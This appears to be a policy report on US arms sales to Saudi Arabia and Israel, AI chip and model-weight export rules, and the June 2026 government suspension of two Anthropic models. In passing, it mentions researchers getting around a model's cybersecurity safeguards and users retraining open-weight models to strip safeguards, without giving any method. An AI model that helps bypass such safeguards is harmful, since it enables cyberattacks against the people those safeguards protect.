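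In March 2026 Trump said the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia had been approved, nearly six months before the State Department announced it. Meanwhile, the war with Iran made the Saudi request more urgent. Iran repeatedly struck the kingdom with drones and missiles, and in July fighting resumed between the Saudi-backed government of Yemen and the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement. Late that month the Saudi defense minister went to Washington to lobby for the jets, according to *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026).

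On September 17, 2026, the State Department notified Congress of a package for Saudi Arabia covering 48 F-35As, 49 engines, communications equipment, training, simulators, spare parts and other support, at an estimated $24.3 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine had earlier estimated that the aircraft, engines and initial spare parts would cost $5.3 billion to $5.7 billion, not counting munitions or contractor support. The difference suggests that a large part of the price is for running the aircraft, which fits the argument that Saudi Arabia would depend heavily on American help.

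The notice includes the department's standard sentence that the sale will not alter the regional military balance, as Gulf News' *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* and several other outlets reported. Forrester appears to be mistaken in describing the notice as a departure from that wording, since i24NEWS quotes the sentence from the formal notice.

*Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF’s military edge* (Israel National News, 2026) cites a report by the broadcaster Kan that Israel's defense establishment opposed selling F-35s to Saudi Arabia, though the government had not done so publicly. A source told Walla that the military would prefer that no other country in the region have the aircraft.

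The Israeli government was expected to ask for weapons that Washington has so far refused to sell it, as compensation. According to The Jerusalem Post, these include bunker-busting munitions, systems for operating deep inside rocky mountains, autonomous strike systems and drone swarms. Israel also wants to help develop and produce classified American weapons.

Congress's 30-day review ended on October 17, and the House was in recess until November, so a joint resolution of disapproval had little chance of passing both chambers in time. The best-known objection came from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, and concerned China, not Israel.

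Senate critics of Saudi Arabia concentrated on other deals. Three senators led a challenge to a $5 billion weapons sale, according to Common Dreams' *Markey, Merkley, and Sanders Lead Charge Against Trump's $5 Billion Saudi Weapons* (2026). On October 15, two days before the F-35 review ended, two of them introduced a resolution against a civil nuclear agreement with the kingdom, according to Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). News coverage from those weeks mentions no resolution against the F-35s, and neither government has announced a signed contract. Congress can still stop the F-35 sale through ordinary legislation until the aircraft are delivered.

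Concerns about China could also still derail the Saudi F-35 sale. In an assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency questioned whether American and Saudi forces could secure the sites where the jets would be kept, citing Chinese personnel's access to Saudi bases and the kingdom's use of Chinese telecommunications technology. In The Jerusalem Post's *Any Saudi F-35 sale must safeguard Israel’s military edge, expert tells 'Post'*, Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington research group, calls for a formal agreement ending Saudi Arabia's worrisome defense and technology ties with China. The UAE's purchase collapsed over similar worries after it had signed letters of agreement, a stage Saudi Arabia has not publicly reached.

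The case shows that the edge guarantee doesn't reserve the best American fighter for Israel. Washington approved the F-35 for a neighbor without the normalization Israel had asked for and despite the Israeli military's reported opposition.

The sale does not show that the administration broke the law. Congress protected Israel's ability to win with few losses rather than its monopoly on an aircraft, and the reasoning behind the determination is classified. Officials could point to the five-year wait, Israel's modifications and whatever Israel receives in return. They would also have to explain how Israel could cope if the UAE or Qatar bought the same jet, because the legal definition of Israel's edge covers threats from possible coalitions.

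The order of events is a better reason for doubt. The president promised the aircraft ten months before the State Department notified Congress, so any official who found that the sale would harm Israel would have had to contradict him.

### No formal refusal on record

There is no public record of the United States formally refusing an arms sale to protect Israel's military edge. The closest case is Washington's long unwillingness to sell F-35s to Arab states, but that was a policy rather than a finding on a particular sale.

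The procedure makes such a refusal unlikely to appear. The State Department has to produce a determination only when it formally notifies Congress of a sale. If officials conclude that a sale would harm Israel's edge, they can tell the buyer informally, ask for changes or let the request sit, all without notifying Congress. The determinations Congress receives will therefore nearly always be favorable, whether the review is strict or a formality.

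Defenders of the system reply that Israel's edge is protected mainly through quiet consultation earlier in the process. The trade publication Army Recognition says the 2020 approval for the UAE came only after close consultation with Israel and adjustments to protect its advantage. It expected similar measures for Saudi Arabia, such as phased deliveries or changes to hardware and software. Former Obama administration officials likewise described consultations lasting several years. The F-15S also supports this view, since officials in Washington chose a coarser radar before the sale went through.

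The F-35 cases give the defenders less support. Washington notified Congress of the UAE sale less than three months after the peace announcement, although the Emirati request was older. The president publicly promised the jets to Saudi Arabia before the consultation, which could then affect only the terms. Steinitz, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 2020, conceded that Israel could not prevent American sales to the Gulf. Consultation seems to have influenced how Washington sells a weapon, and what Israel gets in return, more than whether it sells.

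### Why compensation raises the level of arms

When a neighbor's purchase narrows the gap, Washington can remove something from the neighbor's package or add something to Israel's. Removing something disappoints the buyer, who may turn to China or Europe instead, while adding something satisfies Israel and brings American manufacturers a second order. Administrations therefore have good reasons to prefer adding. When they add, both countries end up better armed, and the neighbor's next request and Israel's next claim both start from this higher level.

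The fighters that Saudi Arabia and Israel have bought since 1978 show how this works.

| Year | Saudi Arabia | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Its first 60 F-15s | 20 more F-15s, on top of the 15 F-15s and 75 F-16s already offered |
| 1992–94 | 72 F-15Ss with a weaker radar | The F-15I, a strike version close to the US Air Force's own F-15E |
| 2010 | 84 F-15SAs, and upgrades for the F-15Ss | Its first order for F-35s |
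| 2026 | Approval to buy 48 F-35s | Expected requests for weapons Washington has so far refused it |

In 1978 Israel and Saudi Arabia were getting the same fighter, and Israel was compensated with a larger number of them. After the Gulf War, Saudi Arabia moved up to a strike aircraft, and Israel got a better one. By 2010 the Saudis were buying strike aircraft with a newer radar than the one in Israel's F-15I, but Israel was moving to a stealth fighter. Saudi Arabia now has approval for that fighter too, and the United States is not offering Israel a more advanced one. That helps explain why Israel's list consists of munitions, autonomous systems and a share in classified development.

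Israel's purchases were only partly compensation for arms sales to its neighbors. Israel needed long-range strike aircraft and stealth mainly because of Iran, and it would probably have sought the F-15I and the F-35 even if Saudi Arabia had bought nothing. The Saudis were also arming against Iran. A neighbor's purchase does strengthen Israel's case for getting a weapon sooner, in greater numbers or with fewer restrictions. Neither country had a reason to stop arming, and Iran could see both getting stronger.

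In its 2020 study of the Emirati offer, the Congressional Research Service listed concern about an arms race among the issues for Congress. Once Saudi Arabia has the F-35, the United States will find it harder to justify refusing it to Qatar or the UAE, and each further sale would give Israel grounds for another claim.

Compensation does not have to be weapons. In 2020 Israel got diplomatic relations with the UAE and a written assurance. The Israeli scholar Efraim Inbar, quoted by JISS, regards American weapons for Arab states as part of what Israel must accept in return for peace, as it did with Egypt and Jordan. Israel received no such peace in exchange for the Saudi F-35s, so weapons are the more obvious compensation.

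Israel's edge also depends on how its weapons are paid for. Saudi Arabia buys its own, while American military grants finance many of Israel's purchases. Advanced fighters have become so expensive that Israel may have to maintain historically high procurement spending to keep buying them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel*. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel is already struggling to finance a third F-15 squadron and additional F-35s. Permission to buy more aircraft is therefore worth less to Israel than it used to be, unless the United States also increases its aid.

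## Country tiers for AI chips and weights, and what replaced them

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 set the same limit on computing power for Israel, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the rest of the middle tier. BIS based the limit on how much computing power a country could hold without becoming a likely place to train or steal one of the world's most capable models. The framework did not require officials to consider how chip sales to Saudi Arabia would affect Israel, as they must for fighter sales.

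The Trump administration never enforced the framework, but it remains the fullest ranking of friendly countries that the United States has published for AI.

### The aim: frontier training in trusted places

When it published the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security said officials from several agencies expected more capable models to help hostile governments and terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. Model weights worried officials even more, because a thief needs only one copy and can send it anywhere instantly.

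BIS therefore wanted developers to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security. It also wanted the large clusters that train such models to be in places with "comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse."

The agency wanted the chip trade to continue. It argued that foreign firms would find useful applications that American firms might miss, and that American developers might need data centers abroad to stay ahead. It tried to slow the spread of the largest clusters while letting smaller ones through, so that developers would have time to understand the risks of each generation of models before it became widely available.

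### Eighteen allies, a middle tier and the embargoed countries

The framework required a license to export advanced chips to any country, then exempted 18 allies. Six were outside Europe (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark). BIS chose countries whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Israel was in the middle tier, as were Poland and Portugal despite their NATO membership.

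A company qualified for the exemption only if it was both located and headquartered in the trusted group, so a Saudi firm could not escape the limits by building in France. The buyer also had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the framework's threshold for controlled weights.

The most restricted tier consisted of Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, Iraq and Lebanon. BIS kept its existing strict rules for this group, under which it normally denies applications.

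Every other country was in the middle tier. BIS would normally approve license applications for a middle-tier country until the chips licensed there reached a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. It would then deny further applications. A government that gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap doubled.

Small orders didn't count toward the cap. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a license. The seller had to notify BIS and ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. If a hundred companies in one country had each used the full allowance, they could have imported 170,000 H100s in a year, more than three times the country's cap. The framework was therefore better at preventing large concentrations of chips than at limiting a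 country's total.

The cap was fairly large by the standards of early 2025. A country that put all 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for controlled weights, in about 23 days at full speed. Real training runs use only part of a chip's peak speed, so two or three months is more realistic. BIS was counting on leading developers to be training on clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

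### Two kinds of approved data center operator

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become approved operators. BIS had created an approval program for data centers in October 2024, and the framework split it in two.

A universal operator had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. One approval let it build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group, but BIS capped the share of its computing power outside the trusted countries at 25 percent in total and 7 percent in any single country. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

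An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. That would still have allowed it to place more computing power in Saudi Arabia than the kingdom's entire cap for licensed chips.

A national operator could be headquartered in any country outside the embargoed group. It had to pass an interagency review of, among other things, its business with Chinese military and government bodies. Each approved company received a separate allowance in each country where it built. The allowance rose every quarter until 2027 and did not count toward the country's cap.

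| Limit in the January 2025 framework | TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Cap for a middle country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same cap after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator, per country, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
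| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The framework did not limit how many national operators could work in one country. Three of them in the UAE could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027, nearly twenty times the country's cap. A middle-tier country's access to computing power would have depended mostly on how many of its companies passed the review and could afford the chips. Rich Gulf states were well placed to afford them, but their companies' ties to China might have hurt them in the review.

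### Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations

The framework also created the first American export control on model weights, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability because developers know it in advance and it tends to rise with performance. The agency acknowledged that better measures might appear. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

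The control also covered weights trained abroad if the developer used chips made with American technology, so an Emirati company couldn't avoid it by training in the UAE.

BIS would normally have denied a license to send controlled weights to most destinations. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies store weights in any country outside the embargoed group if they followed specific security measures. Microsoft could therefore have kept the weights of a leading model in a data center in Israel, but an Israeli company would have needed a license to receive them, which BIS would normally have denied.

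The framework did not restrict access to hosted models. Israeli, Saudi and Emirati customers could have used the most capable American models over a network, just as French customers could, if developers were willing to serve them. The tiers determined who could hold a copy of the weights, and a provider cannot cut off a customer that has its own copy.

BIS did not control open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open publication to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations and in some cases more, without making it subject to the controls.

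Under a second exemption, BIS did not require a license for the weights of a closed model if training it took less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This threshold would rise automatically if open models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a model weaker than one they could download for free. The control could therefore preserve a gap between countries only in models more capable than the best open one.

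### Ceilings on amounts, with no lead for any ally

The framework gave every country in the middle tier the same cap, whatever its size or its neighbors' holdings. BIS could review the allocations every year, and it could double Saudi Arabia's cap without considering Israel's. The framework did not rank the 18 allies among themselves.

The framework would have ended Israel's advantage in access to advanced chips. Since October 2023, BIS had required licenses to export them to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not to Israel. The framework would have put all three countries under the same cap.

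Two of its provisions did measure one party against another. BIS set the national operators' allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The limits on universal operators were shares of each company's own computing power, so most of it would stay in trusted countries however fast the company grew. These provisions protected a lead for the United States and, more loosely, for the trusted countries as a group, but they gave no ally a right to stay ahead of another.

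The presumption that BIS would approve licenses up to the cap was the closest the middle countries came to an access guarantee, but BIS could change that policy.

### From published tiers to individual approvals

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. It told its enforcement officers not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

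No general replacement followed. The Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule in March 2026. On July 14, 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the framework, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

Because the framework's text stayed in the regulations, exporters had to work out which parts BIS still meant to enforce. One question was whether they still needed a license to send chips to companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau, wherever those companies operated. BIS confirmed that they did on May 31, 2026, more than a year after announcing that it would not enforce the framework. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement remained in force because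 it predated the framework.

Meanwhile the administration was making separate arrangements with the Gulf states. On May 15, 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to launch a one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. An H100 draws roughly 1,400 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, so one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. That is about fourteen times the cap the framework would have set for the whole country, though national operators could have built on that scale.

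In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so each company's limit was equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s, well above the framework's cap for a country.

The two companies received the same amount, but no published formula required this. Under the framework, a Saudi official could have looked up what the kingdom and its neighbors were allowed. After May 2025, the amounts depended on negotiations and license conditions. This made it easier for Washington to reward a government or demand safeguards from a particular company, but harder for allies to know what they would be allowed.

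### The UAE's promotion in July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. The official explanation in the Federal Register cites the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its role in the 2026 war, its investments in the United States and its export control system. It does not compare the UAE with its neighbors or discuss how the move would affect them.

BIS also created a list of Emirati buyers that need no license for advanced chips. The list has three parts.

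- **Emirati government agencies**, including the defense ministry and armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42.** Their approval covers chips only and expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

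The list contains no limit on quantity. In November 2025 G42 had permission to buy up to 35,000 chips. Eight months later it could buy as many as its suppliers would sell, while Humain still needed a license.

The expiry date gives Washington some leverage over G42. According to BIS's explanation, the two Emirati companies will have to apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes this to mean moving their headquarters to the United States, but Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define the phrase. (Morgan Lewis also puts the expiry 270 days after April 6, 2027. The 270 days run from July 10, 2026, and end on April 6.)

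Other companies can ask to join the list, and the secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which helps assess Israel's military edge, has no formal role in these decisions. Under the 2025 framework, it would have taken part in the annual review of allocations.

Law firms have described the UAE's new access very differently. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) calls the reclassification one of the most significant expansions of licensing flexibility for a Middle Eastern partner in recent years, and the firm expects AI chips to be among the items that benefit. Morgan Lewis stresses that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE." Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the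 UAE* (2026) notes that the press described advanced computing hardware as license-free for the UAE, but emphasizes that chips are treated separately.

Most Emirati companies still need a license for AI chips, including the investment company MGX, although BIS has promised to review applications involving MGX favorably. The exemption applies only if the owner of the chips and every end user are on the list of exempt companies, so a listed company cannot buy chips for an unlisted one without a license.

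The easing is larger than the length of the list suggests, because the list includes Abu Dhabi's main AI company and several of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. Unlisted firms can probably also rent computing power from the listed companies. BIS concluded in 2009 that the export regulations don't cover providing computing power remotely, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, an Emirati hospital that rents time on Core42's chips would receive a service rather than chips.

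BIS expected the new treatment to save only about 50 license applications a year. That number is a poor measure of the computing power involved, since a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS finally removed most of the framework from the regulations on November 19, 2026. It deleted the weights control and several license exceptions but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the exception for chip manufacturing. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

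The rule restored the license requirement for chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to the five countries with a high diversion risk, including Malaysia and Singapore. American companies operating in those five do not need a license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. In the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing in the export control system.

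The current rules are much looser than the framework for most of the old middle tier. Poland and Portugal would have faced a cap in 2025, but their companies now need no license and have no limit. Singapore was in the same tier but now faces a license requirement for any non-American buyer.

The rule's other main provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the shipper knows the data center will rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the framework would have let a buyer outside the embargoed group import each year without a license.

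The threshold can also apply after delivery. A data center that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company needs no license, but it would need one if it raised the number to 800. BIS adds together facilities that operate as one network, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites. Existing suppliers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

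The new data center control applies to listed Emirati buyers because BIS put it in Part 744 of the export regulations, and the July rule did not exempt them from that part's end-use controls. G42 can therefore import any number of chips for its own purposes but needs a license to rent a Chinese company the equivalent of 800 H100s.

The rule narrows but does not abandon the old view that remote computing is outside export law. A customer from a country that is not under embargo can still rent any amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

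### What Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE can buy without a license

After the November rule, the three countries stand as follows for chips designed for AI data centers.

| Country | Who can buy advanced data center chips without a license | Who needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Any ordinary buyer, in any quantity | Companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau |
| Saudi Arabia | No one | Every buyer, including Humain and American companies |
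| UAE | Government agencies and eight American companies, with G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

Israel is still exempt from the chip license requirement because it is in Country Group A:6. Like data centers everywhere, Israeli data centers must observe the 12-million-TPP threshold for Chinese customers, and other controls on prohibited users still apply.

Israel is also in D:4, which matters when a chip is meant for a weapon. BIS requires licenses for goods going into missiles or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers in D:4 countries, and the July rule lifted these restrictions for the UAE. An ordinary Israeli company can buy a chip more easily than an ordinary Emirati company. But despite the US promise to keep Israel militarily ahead, a chip for an Israeli long-range drone program can need a license when the same chip for an Emirati program does not.

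Saudi Arabia has the least access of the three, but BIS can approve licenses, as it did for Humain. Saudi buyers can also use an older license exception for less powerful data center chips and for advanced chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centers, such as gaming cards. Microsoft can ship advanced chips to its own data center in Malaysia or the UAE without a license, but not to one in Saudi Arabia, because the exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries and the Emirati list. This is odd, since BIS regards Malaysia as a high diversion risk.

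Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to become the template for other Gulf partners. BIS could copy it for Saudi Arabia by adding a list of approved Saudi companies, without a QME determination.

American rules on model weights no longer treat Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates differently. Because weights no longer have a separate classification, an American developer can decide for itself whether to store a closed model's weights in any of the three countries, unless a general control on a forbidden user or purpose applies. Customers in all three can use hosted American models if the provider accepts them, though the government interrupted access to two named models in June 2026.

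## Giving different countries different versions of a model

Whether Washington can give one ally a better version of a model than another, or take a version back, depends first on how the ally gets the model. In June 2026, the government was able to interrupt foreign access to two models because their provider still controlled the computers they ran on.

### What the supplier keeps

A supplier has the most control over a model when it hosts the model. The supplier can record what customers ask, change the model's behavior overnight and cut customers off. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did all three in the summer of 2026. It kept customer data for 30 days to detect attacks on its safeguards, added a new filter to a model it had already released, and switched two models off within hours.

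A foreign state may want the weights on its own soil. If the provider runs the data center there, it can still see how the state uses the model, change it or switch it off, although the host government could seize the machines. If the state holds the weights itself, as a defense ministry might insist on to keep its questions secret, the provider loses these powers. The provider can withhold the next version, but the old one will work as well in ten years as when it was delivered.

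An open-weight release gives every country the same file, so it cannot put one ally ahead of another. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The United States keeps less control over an exported fighter aircraft than over a hosted model, but more than over a copy of the weights. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a fighter as "largely fixed once delivered", which is true of the airframe and radar. But the buyer depends on American spare parts and software updates, and without them the fleet declines over months or years.

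| What the foreign state has | Can the supplier change it? | Can the supplier watch its use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes, within hours |
| Weights in a local data center that the provider runs | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the host government seizes the machines |
| Its own copy of the weights | No, but it can offer new versions | No | No |
| Open weights | No, but it can publish new versions | No | No |
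| Fighter aircraft | Yes, through updates and upgrades | Partly, through support staff | Slowly, by stopping parts and support |

### The order of June 12, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. On June 9 Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had automated filters that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

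Three days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The term covers everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to a British official in London and to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Israelis, Saudis and Japanese lost access on the same terms.

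Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the weakness could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

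Anthropic later ran its own tests in its defense and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. These models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the order did not cover. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

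Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, as saying he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Either way, allied governments lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

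Lutnick withdrew the order in two steps. On June 26 a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The list held more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

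On June 30, after the order had been in place for 18 days, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

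### The legal basis and the doubts about it

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

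Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

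The main doubt is whether using a hosted model is an export. The regulations treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is hardly a release, because the user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS has held since 2009 that remote computing is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

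Commerce could reply that a user who sends a model enough questions can train a similar model on the answers, a method called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is a poor precedent for that argument, because the rule on foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes machine-readable code, even though an engineer can sometimes recover a program's source code from it.

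Rozenshtein suggests a narrower legal basis. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might count. That could justify controls on particular answers, but it could justify a ban on every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters were failing to block such answers, which was in dispute. A control on the weights would be easier to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees because the weights never left the company's servers.

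The order's breadth is a second weakness. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds that way.

The procedure also drew objections. On June 18 four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the Export Control Reform Act, and whether it had judged other models by the same standard. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and maintained that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but the letter cutting off allies did not need their approval.

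A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left a court little reason to settle the question. BIS's November rule on remote access works by licensing shipments of chips to data centers and does not build on the letter's theory.

The government may not need a secure legal basis to influence a release. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, though the government had issued no public order. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. S&P Global reported that Kessler told Congress BIS could restrict the models of developers who skipped the review.

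### Who had access to Mythos

On July 1, Fable 5 became available worldwide again. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organizations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for its foreign partners. The order had not covered the older Mythos Preview, so foreign partners that already had it could keep using it.

Allied access to the Mythos models in 2026 was uneven and changed from month to month.

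| Government body or alliance | Access in 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview in April, and later Mythos 5 | Safety testing, but no Mythos 5.1 before its September launch |
| Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI | None as of April | Talks with Anthropic, without direct testing |
| EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Mythos 5 from September | Defensive use only, without Mythos 5.1 |
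| NATO | Mythos, as a member of Project Glasswing | Anthropic's security requirements for partners |

Britain started with the best access. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. British banks, however, still had no access in May. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but there seemed to be a political hold-up, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says*.

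On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes most of the organizations as providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing press reports. Twelve were among the 18 allies that the January 2025 framework exempted from chip limits, and the other two were Switzerland and India, so Anthropic's choices were close to the government's abandoned list. Glenbrook's list is incomplete, but it includes no Middle Eastern state, so nothing public shows Israel getting Mythos ahead of its neighbors.

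ENISA waited the longest. Anthropic offered it access around the end of May, after weeks of negotiation, but the June 12 order ended the offer within days. The two sides also spent months arguing over how much access ENISA would get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations.

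The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch either. Comparable American organizations did, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation and no government order is publicly known, so it is unclear who decided to give Britain less access.

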